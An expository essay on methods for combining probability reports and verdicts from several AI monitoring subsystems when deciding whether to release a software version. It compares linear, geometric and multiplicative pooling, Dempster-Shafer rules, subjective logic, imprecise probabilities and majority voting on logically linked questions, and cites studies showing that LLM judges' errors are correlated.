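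Suppose the company runs one more test on the version in Profile A and shows the result to all four subsystems. Safe versions pass this test 90% of the time and unsafe ones 60% of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds of safety by 1.5. The company can let each subsystem update its report and then pool the updated reports, or it can pool the old reports and then update the pooled probability.

Linear pooling gives 0.784 if the subsystems update on the test result before pooling, and 0.818 if they pool first. These figures are on opposite sides of the threshold, so anyone who controls when the subsystems see the test result also controls the decision. Geometric pooling gives 0.89 in either order. This independence from order is called external Bayesianity, after Bayes' rule for updating probabilities on evidence.

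Geometric rules have this property and preserve unanimity. Some rules whose weights vary with the profile also have both properties. Dietrich and List say that nobody has yet found a fully convincing set of axioms that singles out geometric pooling.

Elkin and Pettigrew defend linear pooling on this point. If two equally expert people at a racecourse disagree about whether a certain horse won yesterday, and then learn that it did, the one who thought it likely has shown better judgement and should perhaps count for more from then on. A theorem that Raiffa published in 1968 shows exactly how the weights must change, which is in proportion to the probability that each person gave to the evidence. In the release example, the tester would have expected the version to pass the new test with probability 0.885, and the security monitor with probability 0.66. The security monitor's weight falls from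 0.25 to 0.20, the others rise slightly, and the average of the updated reports becomes 0.818, the same as when the company pools before updating. This removes the inconsistency, though one passed test is weak evidence that the security monitor is a poor judge.

The case for geometric pooling assumes that all the subsystems have the same information and differ only in how they interpret it. In Profile A, this would mean that the security monitor read the same logs as the other subsystems and drew a different conclusion. If it inspected a component that no other subsystem had inspected, the argument fails.

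### Evidence that only one subsystem has seen

When subsystems hold separate evidence, even unanimity preservation (keeping a probability they all share) is doubtful. Elkin and Pettigrew repeat an example of a doctor who is 97% confident about a dose and then learns that an equally good colleague is 96% confident. Most people would say the first doctor should become more confident, but any average of the two figures would slightly lower her confidence.

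Dietrich and List propose a different condition for such cases. The pooled result should be the same whether one subsystem takes in private evidence before the company pools or the company adds that evidence to the pool afterwards. They prove that only multiplicative rules meet this condition. If only the tester learns that the version passed the test from the previous example, the tester's odds rise by a factor of 1.5, and so do the multiplicative pool's. The geometric pool's odds rise by a factor of only about 1.11, because the tester has a quarter of the weight.

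This is a disadvantage if the subsystems all saw the same test, because multiplicative pooling then counts the result four times and multiplies the odds by about 5.1. Elkin and Pettigrew still count multiplicative rules as externally Bayesian, because their version of the condition covers only evidence that rules some outcomes out completely, and ruling an outcome out four times has the same effect as ruling it out once.

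Multiplicative pooling also needs a prior, which is the probability of safety before any subsystem has looked at this version. If all the subsystems start from the same prior, each report already includes it, so the product of four reports counts it four times. The company has to divide out three of them. With report odds o₁ to oₙ and prior odds o₀, the pooled odds are

(o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ) / o₀ⁿ⁻¹.

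The simplest form of the rule assumes an even prior, 0.5, for which the odds are 1 and the division changes nothing. Other priors change the result a great deal:

| Prior probability of safety | Profile A | Profile B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.99 |
| 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Suppose 95% of the company's versions are safe and every subsystem starts from that figure. The tester and the planner, at 0.95, have then found no evidence either way. The data checker, at 0.90, has found something mildly worrying, and the security monitor something alarming. The pooled probability is 0.11, which is lower than any of the four reports. Multiplicative pooling, which gave the strongest support for release, now supports halting more strongly than the minimum does, even though the profile is the same. A company that wants to use multiplicative pooling has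 to find out what probability each subsystem started from.

None of these rules meets every proposed condition. Elkin and Pettigrew's survey includes a condition called No Regrets, which requires that a bet at the pooled price have no expected loss under any group member's probability. No single number can satisfy it when the reports differ. If the company paid 0.75 for a bet that pays 1 if the version in Profile A is safe, its expected loss would be 0.55 under the security monitor's probability of 0.20. If it sold the bet at that price, its expected loss would be 0.20 under the tester's probability of 0.95. The company can avoid both expected losses only by keeping a range of probabilities from 0.20 to 0.95, buying only at the bottom of the range and selling only at the top.

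### The case for upco

Multiplicative pooling with an even prior also goes by the name "upco", and Pettigrew and Weisberg are its main recent defenders. If a company is 40% confident that a version is safe and reads an outside estimate of 80%, upco gives

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 0.73,

while averaging gives 0.60.

One argument for upco comes from *Jeffrey Pooling* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2025). When a company changes its probability for one event, it usually has to change its probabilities for related events too. The standard method, Jeffrey conditionalization, sets the new probability of the first event and keeps the probabilities of everything else given that the event does or doesn't happen. The argument's premise is that if the company hears from one source about one event and from another source about a related event, the order shouldn't affect its final probabilities.

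Their worked example has two related claims, such as that a component is secure and that the whole release is safe. The company starts with a probability of 0.3 that both are true, 0.1 that only the first is, 0.2 that only the second is, and 0.4 that neither is. One source then gives 0.8 for the first claim, and another gives 0.6 for the second. With upco, the company's probability for the second claim ends at 0.72 whichever source it hears first. With averaging, it ends at 0.59 if the company hears about the component first and 0.63 if it hears about the release first.

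Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that upco is the only rule that guarantees this result and also meets four conditions. Swapping the two probabilities must not change the pooled probability. The pooled probability must not jump when one of the two changes gradually. Two probabilities of 0.5 must pool to 0.5. When one of the two is 0.5, raising the other must raise the pooled probability.

Pettigrew and Weisberg acknowledge that the first condition suits only sources that are equally competent and well informed, and that the order of consultation should sometimes matter, as with a pundit who gives wild answers if you consult a rival first. The third condition seems to me the weakest. They defend it by saying that "two empty heads are no better than one", which assumes that a report of 0.5 expresses no opinion. But if 95% of versions are safe, a subsystem that reports 0.5 has detected evidence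 of a problem. Two such reports based on separate evidence should lower the probability of safety to 0.05.

*Pooling, Products, and Priors* addresses part of this problem by working out when upco gives the same answer as learning the other party's evidence. Suppose you and a friend both start by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. You each toss it 20 times in private, and you get 5 heads while your friend gets 15. Averaging your resulting probability distributions gives a curve with two humps, near a quarter and three quarters. Upco gives a single hump around one half, exactly the distribution you would get from seeing all 40 tosses.

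This works because the two sets of tosses are independent once the bias is fixed and because your friend started with no preference among the biases. If your friend started from another prior that you know, you can divide it out. If you don't know it, upco in effect merges the two priors before adding the evidence. That may be acceptable when you think your friend's prior reflects experience you lack.

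Pettigrew and Weisberg themselves raise a further difficulty with upco, which counts evidence twice when the same parties pool more than once. Suppose two agents start at even odds that a release is safe. One finds evidence that multiplies the odds by 2, the other finds evidence that multiplies them by 3, and after pooling both hold odds of 6 to 1. One agent then finds new evidence that doubles its odds to 12 to 1, the other finds nothing, and they pool again. Upco multiplies 12 by 6 and gives odds of 72 to 1, a probability of 0.99, when the evidence supports only 12 to 1, or 0.92. The agents can correct for this by dividing out the evidence they already shared, but they need a record of it. Agents that discuss a release several times before reporting on it would need such a record for every exchange.

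### Treating the reports as data

The most thorough method doesn't combine the reports with a formula at all. Supra-Bayesian pooling, which Morris introduced in 1974, treats the whole profile as a piece of evidence, like a reading on an instrument. The company asks how often it would see this profile if the version were safe and how often if it were unsafe:

odds of safety = prior odds × P(profile if safe) / P(profile if unsafe).

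Suppose the company has records of 40 earlier versions that three subsystems rated high and the security monitor rated low, and 30 of them turned out to be unsafe. If those records are representative, a new version with the same pattern of ratings has a 0.25 probability of being safe. The company doesn't need to know whether the tester is overconfident, whether the planner copies the tester, or which prior the subsystems started from, because the frequencies already reflect these factors.

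The drawback is that it needs a lot of data. If four subsystems round their reports to the nearest tenth, there are 11⁴ = 14,641 possible profiles, and most companies will never have seen most of them. A model has to fill the gaps, and Dietrich and List say it is unclear where such a model would come from or how a group could agree on it. I think this is less of an obstacle for one company with a log of past releases than for a panel of experts. The company could record just two figures, the security monitor's report and the average of the other three. Rounded to tenths, these give at most 121 combinations and still distinguish Profile A from Profile B.

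### How much the reporters share

Most real cases fall between fully shared and fully separate evidence. A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough measure of where a group stands. Suppose n reporters have errors of the same variance, σ², and every pair of errors has the same correlation, r, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for errors that always move together. The variance of their average error is σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. An average of m independent reporters would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reporters:

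m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Four reporters with a pairwise correlation of r = 0.5 count as 4/2.5 = 1.6 independent reporters. Adding more reporters with the same correlation never raises that number above 1/r, which is 2 in this case.

The effective number also suggests a compromise between the two multiplying rules. The exponents on the odds sum to 1 in geometric pooling and to n in the simplest multiplicative rule, but Elkin and Pettigrew allow any positive sum. With a sum of 1.6 and an even prior, Profile A gets a probability of 0.94. With a prior of 0.95 and the matching correction, it gets 0.71, so the prior can still change the decision. This compromise is exactly right when the subsystems' evidence consists of equally precise measurements whose errors are normally distributed and equally correlated, and is a rough guide otherwise.

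Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared answers to multiple-choice questions from 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. For each pair of models, it measured how often they chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. This keeps good models from looking alike because they are often right. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that the models agreed 60% of the time on some of the benchmarks. With four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The correlation was higher among more accurate models.

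Kohli tested nine models from seven model families as a panel of judges. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The mean correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. A majority vote was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single judge, but would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges' errors had been independent. On the 319 items where all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors had been independent. Methods that weight judges by their accuracy or estimate their error rates recovered at most 11% of the majority vote's shortfall, even with access to the correct answers.

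Some of this may reflect the test material. The "correct" answer was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so a model that sides with 45 people against 55 hasn't clearly made a mistake. To allow for this, Kohli grouped items by how much people disagreed, and found that shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with finer groups.

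Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) ran a similar test with newer models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompt styles each. On 1,133 pairs of answers with a known better answer, the mean correlation between judges was 0.21, so the ten counted as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91% to 93% of the time on 400 pairs. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as 1.41 independent judges. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Using models from different companies didn't help much, since three Gemini models, all from one company, had a lower correlation of 0.42 on the same pairs.

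A higher effective number doesn't always mean better decisions. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, the effective number rose to 3.83, but the majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. The small models made different mistakes, but many more of them. The researchers warn that the effective number doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. They also found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation can fall while majority decisions get worse. A designer therefore needs to check which subsystems fail together as well as the average correlation.

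These studies concern votes, whereas *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) concerns probabilities, which makes it closer to the release example. It compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found error correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. Excluding questions whose answers the models might have seen in training gave a mean of 0.78. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that asking all three models is only marginally more informative than asking one.

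The formula would turn 0.77 into 1.2 effective forecasters, but it isn't safe to use it that way. If an error is the difference between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, then two forecasters' errors always share the outcome. The two subsystems in the earlier example, which ran separate tests and reported 0.8 or 0.2, make unrelated mistakes, yet their forecast errors have a correlation of 0.64. A company that wants to know how much evidence its subsystems share should measure the correlation separately among safe versions and among unsafe versions. In this example, both correlations would be 0.

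## Combining reports that admit ignorance or conflict

A subsystem may report a 0.5 probability of safety because its evidence is evenly balanced or because it has no evidence. A pooled probability of 0.5 can also hide a contradiction. If one subsystem reports 0.99 and another 0.01, then linear, geometric and simple multiplicative pooling all return 0.5. A company with no evidence should run tests, while one with two confident, contradictory reports should find out which is wrong.

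*Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002) describes an expert who thinks component A caused a system failure with probability 0.3 and knows nothing about the other two possible causes, B and C. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the traditional approach splits the remaining 0.7 equally, which makes the expert appear to have a precise estimate of 0.35 for both B and C. Dempster-Shafer theory, subjective logic and imprecise probabilities can all avoid this false precision.

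### Belief and plausibility

Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster began in 1967 and Glenn Shafer developed in 1976, lets a source support a set of outcomes without dividing that support among them. The amount of support for a set is called its mass. Masses are never negative and add up to 1, and the empty set has a mass of 0. For example, an expert can give a mass of 0.3 to A and 0.7 to "B or C" without giving any to B or C separately.

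The belief in a claim is the total mass of the sets that guarantee it, and its plausibility is the total mass of the sets compatible with it. For the expert, B has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.7. They act as lower and upper bounds on the probability of B.

Suppose the tester gives a mass of 0.9 to "safe" and 0.1 to "safe or unsafe", which expresses ignorance. The security monitor gives 0.8 to "unsafe" and 0.2 to "safe or unsafe". Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other, and assigns the product to whatever the two sets have in common:

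| | Security monitor: unsafe (0.8) | Security monitor: safe or unsafe (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Tester: safe (0.9) | Conflict: 0.72 | Safe: 0.18 |
| Tester: safe or unsafe (0.1) | Unsafe: 0.08 | Safe or unsafe: 0.02 |

"Safe" and "unsafe" have nothing in common, so their product counts as conflict. The total conflict is K, here 0.72. The rule discards it and divides the other products by 1 − K so that they add up to 1 again. In general, the combined mass of a set Z is

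m(Z) = [sum of m₁(X) × m₂(Y) over all X and Y whose overlap is Z] / (1 − K).

Dividing by 0.28 gives masses of about 0.64 for "safe", 0.29 for "unsafe" and 0.07 for "safe or unsafe". Safety has a belief of 0.64 and a plausibility of 0.71, both below the threshold of 0.8, so the company should halt. The company can't tell from those two figures that the rule discarded 72% of the mass unless it also records K.

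The rule also assumes that the sources are independent. If two subsystems read the same log and each assigns 0.6 to "safe" and 0.4 to "safe or unsafe", the combined mass for "safe" is 0.84, although the second report adds no evidence. Multiplicative pooling also counts shared evidence twice.

### Zadeh's example

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. In his example, two doctors diagnose the same patient. One assigns a probability of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, while the other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. Sentz and Ferson restate the example with two experts judging which component caused a failure. The first assigns 0.99 to A and 0.01 to B, and the second assigns 0.99 to C and 0.01 to B.

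The experts' only overlap is on B, where the product is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Everything else is conflict:

K = (0.99 × 0.99) + (0.99 × 0.01) + (0.01 × 0.99) = 0.9999.

Dividing 0.0001 by 1 − 0.9999 gives B a mass of 1. The rule therefore assigns complete certainty to a cause that both experts considered very unlikely. *An introduction to DSmT* (2009), which presents a rival theory of evidence, points out that B gets a mass of 1 however small the two masses for B are, as long as both are above zero.

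But the result follows from what the experts reported. The first ruled out C by giving it nothing, and the second ruled out A. If both are completely reliable, only B is left, however unlikely it seemed beforehand. Multiplicative pooling with the same numbers and an even prior also gives B a probability of 1. Sentz and Ferson say that a rule of this type suits situations where all the sources are reliable.

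Allowing a small amount of doubt about each source removes the paradox. The company can do this by discounting, which means multiplying each source's masses by the source's reliability and moving the remainder to "any of the three". With a reliability of 0.99 for both experts, Dempster's rule gives about 0.49 each to A and C and only 0.015 to B. A company that uses Dempster's rule without discounting assumes that its subsystems never rule out the truth, which is hard to believe of any monitoring program.

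Another response is to assume only that at least one source is right. Each product then goes to the union of the two sets, so 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 goes to "A or C". *Zadeh Example*, from the documentation for the statistical language R, draws on a paper by Rolf Haenni and reports matching figures, with a plausibility of 0.99 each for meningitis and concussion and about 0.02 for a tumour. *DSmT*, another paper on the rival theory, objects that Haenni solved a modified example, not Zadeh's original. That is true, but the original produces its strange answer only because of the assumptions Haenni changed.

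Zadeh and Ralescu (2013) argue in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* that some reports shouldn't be combined at all. They use a table with one row per individual and one column per source, where each entry is a set of possible values. If both sources are right, the two entries in every row must overlap. In the failure example, 99% of the rows would have "A" in the first column, but no entry in the second column would contain A, so no table can meet this condition.

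This test would rule out much more than Zadeh's example. When every entry names a single outcome, two entries overlap only if they are identical, so sources must report the same probabilities to pass. No two differing reports in Profile A could be combined. The test makes sense if masses are meant as exact frequencies in one population, but a company whose subsystems are estimating the same unknown fact needs a way to combine estimates that differ.

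### Where the conflict goes

Ronald Yager's alternative uses the same products as Dempster's rule but doesn't divide them by 1 − K. It adds the conflict, K, to the mass for "any of the three", which represents ignorance. In the failure example, B keeps its mass of 0.0001 and the other 0.9999 is assigned to ignorance.

| Rule | Belief and plausibility of A | Belief and plausibility of B |
|---|---|---|
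| Dempster | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Yager | 0 and 0.9999 | 0.0001 and 1 |
| At least one source is right | 0 and 0.99 | 0.0001 and 0.02 |
| Average | 0.495 and 0.495 | 0.01 and 0.01 |

The figures for C are the same as for A. Yager's rule is too cautious here, because it leaves B fully plausible even though both experts doubted it. Sentz and Ferson note the related oddity that the belief in B is far lower than either expert's own figure. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* compares several rules on a milder version, with 0.9 and 0.1 in place of 0.99 and 0.01. Dempster's rule still gives full belief to the cause that both sources thought unlikely, and Yager's assigns 0.99 to ignorance. A rule by Dubois and Prade puts 0.81 on the pair of causes that the sources favoured, which seems the most useful of the three answers.

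In the release example, Yager's rule gives 0.18 to "safe", 0.08 to "unsafe" and 0.74 to "safe or unsafe". The probability of safety could then be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.92, so the company can't tell whether it is above 0.8. Dempster's rule had put it between 0.64 and 0.71, which is below 0.8 and meant a halt. The two rules combine the same reports and differ only in how they treat the conflict.

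Toshiyuki Inagaki proposed a family of rules that includes both Dempster's and Yager's. A parameter, k, controls how much of the conflict the rule removes by rescaling. In the failure example, k = 0 reproduces Yager's rule, k = 10,000 reproduces Dempster's, and k = 5,000 gives B a mass of about 0.5. The designer could therefore get almost any answer by choosing k, and Sentz and Ferson found no well-justified procedure for choosing it.

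The company still has to turn the masses into one number before it can compare them with a threshold. A simple method splits the mass for "safe or unsafe" equally between the two, which gives a probability of safety of 0.68 under Dempster's rule and 0.55 under Yager's. This split removes the distinction between ignorance and balanced evidence. Both rules have already removed the record of conflict, Dempster's by dividing by 1 − K and Yager's by adding 0.72 of conflict to 0.02 of ignorance. Yager's rule also gives results that depend on the order of the reports if the company adds the conflict to ignorance before the last report arrives. Yager's solution is to keep the raw products and move the conflict only after combining all the reports.

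### Keeping track of the amount of evidence

Subjective logic is a form of probabilistic logic that builds on the same ideas. An opinion about a yes-or-no claim consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1, together with a base rate a, the probability that the claim would have without any specific evidence. As van der Heijden, Kopp and Kargl (2018), in *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic*, explain, an opinion becomes a single probability through the formula

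P = b + a × u.

Each opinion also corresponds to an amount of evidence. With r observations in favour of the claim and s against it,

b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2).

Uncertainty is 1 when there are no observations, and each new observation lowers it. The constant 2 sets how much weight the base rate has relative to the observations.

This makes it easy to treat independent and shared evidence differently. Suppose each subsystem in Profile B bases its 0.75 on six earlier versions that resembled the new one, five of which were safe. With a base rate of 0.5, each subsystem has a belief of 0.625, a disbelief of 0.125 and an uncertainty of 0.25, so P = 0.625 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.75.

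If the four subsystems looked at different versions, the company has 24 cases, 20 of them safe. Cumulative fusion adds the observations and gives an uncertainty of 0.08 and a probability of 0.81, just above the threshold, so the company should release the version. If all four looked at the same six versions, the company has only six cases. Averaging fusion takes the mean of the observations, so the uncertainty stays at 0.25 and the probability at 0.75, and the company should halt. *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (2007) recommends averaging for observers who have assessed the same evidence but may have interpreted it differently.

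The same paper describes fission, which removes one contributor's opinion from a combined opinion to recover the rest. For cumulative fusion, this means subtracting observations. If the total is 20 safe versions and 4 unsafe ones, removing a subsystem that contributed 5 safe and 1 unsafe leaves 15 safe and 3 unsafe. Agents that repeatedly pool their opinions could use fission to avoid counting shared evidence twice.

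A report with zero uncertainty corresponds to infinite evidence, so cumulative fusion discards every opinion based on a finite number of observations. Van der Heijden and colleagues found that earlier formulas divided by zero when only some of the opinions had zero uncertainty, and their correction makes the discarding explicit. The mathematics is sound, but a single agent that wrongly claims to be certain would override all the others. A designer who uses cumulative fusion should set a minimum above zero for u.

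Computing P discards this structure. Suppose the base rate of safe versions is 0.95 and nobody has examined the new one. The uncertainty is then 1 and P is 0.95, the same figure the tester reports in Profile A after running its tests. If the company can only release or halt, releasing may be the right choice, because 0.95 is a reasonable estimate. If the company can also investigate, the high uncertainty is a good reason to do so, but P does not show it.

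For an opinion about a single fact rather than a repeatable process, Van der Heijden and colleagues recommend raising the uncertainty as far as possible as the last step before a decision. If an analyst does this after combining two opinions and then adds a third, the third gets too much influence, so they advise going back to the original opinions whenever new information arrives.

Subjective logic is less useful for detecting conflict. If one subsystem has observed 98 safe versions and no unsafe ones, and another has observed 98 unsafe versions and no safe ones, their probabilities of safety are 0.99 and 0.01. Cumulative fusion combines these into 98 safe and 98 unsafe observations, the same result it would give for two subsystems that had each observed 49 safe and 49 unsafe versions.

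### Keeping the whole range

The simplest way to preserve a disagreement is to use an imprecise probability, which is a set of probabilities that the company treats as all still possible. For Profile A, the set could contain the three different figures that the subsystems reported, 0.20, 0.90 and 0.95, or every number from 0.20 to 0.95. The philosopher Isaac Levi defended the full range. He argued that when experts disagree, no compromise between them is uniquely rational, so a group should suspend judgement among all weighted averages of their views until it has inquired further.

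Sets of this kind meet more of the axioms for pooling than any single-number rule in Elkin and Pettigrew's survey. For example, the company gets the same result whether it updates before or after pooling. If every subsystem learns that the version passed a test that multiplies the odds of safety by 1.5, the range for Profile A moves from 0.20–0.95 to about 0.27–0.97 in either order. The plain list of reports also preserves independence when all the subsystems agree on it, but the full range doesn't because it includes averages of the reports.

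The table below shows two subsystems' reports under each method in the three situations that a pooled 0.5 can hide. In the second situation, each subsystem has seen 49 safe and 49 unsafe versions. In the third, one has seen 98 safe versions and the other 98 unsafe ones. The row for K treats the subsystems' probabilities as masses and assigns no mass to ignorance.

| | No evidence | Balanced evidence | Contradiction |
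|---|---|---|---|
| Average, with a base rate of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| K in Dempster's rule | 0 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| Uncertainty after cumulative fusion | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Range of probabilities | 0 to 1 | 0.5 only | 0.01 to 0.99 |

K is easy to misread, because it is 0.5 in the second column even though the two subsystems agree completely. The range separates balanced evidence from contradiction, but it is almost the same for contradiction as for no evidence. A company that wants to distinguish all three situations could keep both the range and the uncertainty, which takes two or three numbers instead of one.

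A range is also very sensitive to extreme reports. Elkin and Pettigrew describe an expert who submits a figure close to 0 or 1 without good grounds and stretches the group's range to 0.01–0.99. The group could give that expert less weight, but they say the best way to weight members of such a set is far from settled. Adding another subsystem can't narrow the range, so a company with fifty monitors will usually have a wider range than one with four, despite having more evidence.

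It is also hard to tell whether a source of ranges is any good. Statisticians have well-established methods for scoring probabilities against outcomes, but Elkin and Pettigrew report that nobody has a fully satisfactory measure of accuracy for sets of probabilities, and that several impossibility theorems are obstacles to finding one. A company could check how often its range was wide and what happened next, but it would have no standard score for comparing two ways of constructing ranges.

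### Acting on a range

Maximality, a rule for making decisions with a set of probabilities, ranks one action above another only if the first has a better expected result under every probability in the set. It eliminates an action only if some other action ranks above it. Another rule, Γ-Maximin (gamma-maximin), compares actions by their worst expected result within the set and chooses the action for which that result is best.

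Suppose again that releasing an unsafe version costs 4 and halting a safe one costs 1. Across the range for Profile A, the expected losses are:

| Action | If the probability of safety is 0.20 | If it is 0.95 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 3.20 | 0.20 | 3.20 |
| Halt | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Investigate, if that reveals the truth | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If the company can only release or halt, Maximality rejects neither action, because each is better at one end of the probability range. Γ-Maximin chooses to halt. If the company can also investigate, investigating has the lowest worst-case loss. It ties with one of the other actions at each end of the range and is strictly better than both everywhere in between.

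For Profile B, the range is the single figure 0.75, so both rules reduce to comparing ordinary expected losses, and the company halts if investigating would reveal nothing. The range leads to the right action in both profiles, even though their average is the same. But it doesn't show whether an investigation would settle the matter.

Critics object that sets of probabilities lead to indecision. Under Maximality, a company that can't investigate has no answer for Profile A and needs a default, such as keeping the current version. The default then decides every disputed case, as it did for the pizza committee. Levi's advice to inquire further is sensible when there is time, but an automatic system sometimes has to act within seconds.

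Γ-Maximin nearly always gives an answer, but it uses only the lowest report, which determines the worst case for releasing, and the highest, which determines the worst case for halting. If nineteen subsystems reported 0.95 and one reported 0.20, the decision would be the same as for Profile A. When the highest report is 0.95, the rule selects releasing over halting only if the lowest report is above about 0.76.

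Both rules reduce the probabilities to single numbers only when the company calculates the expected loss of each action. A company that uses a single health score has to pick a point from the range before it considers any action. Picking the lower end, 0.20, is the same as using the minimum rule, and the midpoint, 0.575, depends only on the two most extreme reports.

A second objection is that new evidence can make a range wider, which is called dilation. Suppose exactly half of the versions of a certain kind are safe, so the probability that one is safe is 0.5. The company buys a scanner that labels each version safe or unsafe and is equally accurate on safe and unsafe versions. The scanner is right 90% of the time if it was wired correctly, but only 10% of the time if it was wired backwards. The company has no idea how likely each case is, so it treats the accuracy as anything from 0.1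 to 0.9.

If the scanner labels a version safe, the probability that it is safe equals the scanner's accuracy, which ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. If the label is "unsafe", the probability is one minus the accuracy, which has the same range. Either way, the scan replaces a precise probability of 0.5 with a very wide range. If the company can only release or halt, under Γ-Maximin it should halt both before and after the scan, but the worst expected loss from halting rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A company that wanted to keep that figure low would accept an added loss of up to 0.4 to avoid seeing the result of a free test.

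Defenders of imprecise probabilities can reply that the wider range is accurate, because the company does not know what the scanner's result means. The company could stay at 0.5 by assuming the scanner is equally likely to be right or wrong, but it would be making up that accuracy figure. The reply justifies the wider range better than it justifies paying to avoid information, which is a fault in the worst-case rule. In practice, the company can test the scanner on versions whose safety it already knows, and leave the scanner's labels out of the decision until it has done so.

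## Combining verdicts, preferences and values

Subsystems often report verdicts, rankings or ratings instead of probabilities. Counting votes or averaging ratings is as easy as averaging probabilities, but the result may contradict itself or reject an action that every agent favors.

### Majorities that contradict one another

Suppose three monitors check whether a release is authentic, which requires both a valid signature and an unchanged configuration. They return these verdicts:

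| | Signature valid | Configuration unchanged | Release authentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monitor 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Monitor 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each monitor's verdicts are consistent, but the majority verdicts aren't. A company that went with the majority on each question would conclude that the release meets both conditions for authenticity but isn't authentic.

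The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager found this pattern in courts. A defendant is liable for breach of contract only if a valid contract existed and the defendant broke it, and three judges can split on these questions as the monitors do. List and Pettit (2002) call the general problem the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* and prove that it affects many rules besides majority voting.

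Their theorem applies to any group of two or more members who judge at least two separate claims, the combined claim that both are true, and the negation of that combined claim. Each member's verdicts must be complete (for each claim, the member accepts it or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the member also accepts whatever follows from the claims it accepts). No aggregation rule can guarantee group verdicts with these properties while meeting three conditions. Universal domain requires the rule to work for every possible combination of such verdicts. Anonymity requires the result to stay the same if members swap their verdicts. Systematicity requires the group's verdict on a claim to depend only on the members' verdicts on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

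The table is enough to prove the theorem for three monitors. Two monitors accept that the signature is valid, two accept that the configuration is unchanged, and two accept that the release is not authentic. Anonymity and systematicity therefore require the group to treat these three claims alike. If the group accepts all of them, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none of them, completeness requires it to accept that the release is authentic, which implies the two conditions it did not accept.

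### Voting on the conditions or on the conclusion

The company can give up systematicity by voting on some questions and deducing the rest. It approves the release if it votes on the signature and the configuration, but rejects the release if it votes only on authenticity.

The better choice depends partly on the costs of each kind of mistake. Suppose each monitor is right about each condition 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority of three is then right about a single condition 89.6% of the time, and the two methods approve the following shares of releases:

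| Type of release | Vote on the conditions | Vote on authenticity |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic | 80.3% | 70.5% |
| One condition fails | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| Both conditions fail | 1.1% | 0.5% |

Voting on the conditions approves more releases of every type than voting on authenticity does. If half of all releases are authentic and half fail one condition, the two methods have the same expected loss when approving a bad release is four times as harmful as rejecting a good one. Voting on authenticity is better when that ratio is higher. If 95% of releases are authentic and the rest fail one condition, voting on authenticity is better only when the ratio exceeds 76.

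Voting separately on each condition becomes more dangerous as the number of conditions grows. In an example from List and Pettit, three employees who own their company will give up a pay rise to buy a safety device only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different condition, so every condition passes by two votes to one, although all three employees oppose the purchase. Three monitors could likewise each find a different fault in a release, and a vote on the conditions would approve a release that every monitor would reject. Such a vote treats a monitor's not finding a fault as evidence that the fault is absent, which makes sense only if the monitor looked for it.

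The company also has to decide which claims count as conditions. A fourth monitor might compare the whole release with a trusted copy, find a difference, and infer that either the signature or the configuration must be wrong. This monitor starts from authenticity and draws conclusions about the other claims. List and Pettit say that no independent standard makes some claims prior to others, so the members of a group may disagree about which claims to vote on.

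In a running system, the order of the questions may settle this by accident. If the monitors vote first on the signature and then on the configuration, the company is committed to authenticity. If they vote first on authenticity and then on the signature, the company has to conclude that the configuration has changed, although most of the monitors think it hasn't.

### Other ways to keep verdicts consistent

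Another method is to choose the consistent set of verdicts that overrules the fewest individual answers. This treats every question equally, but in the example it produces a three-way tie. Accepting the release overrules four answers: Monitor 2's verdicts on configuration and authenticity, and Monitor 3's on signature and authenticity. Adopting all of Monitor 2's verdicts also overrules four, as does adopting all of Monitor 3's. The first option approves the release, and the other two reject it.

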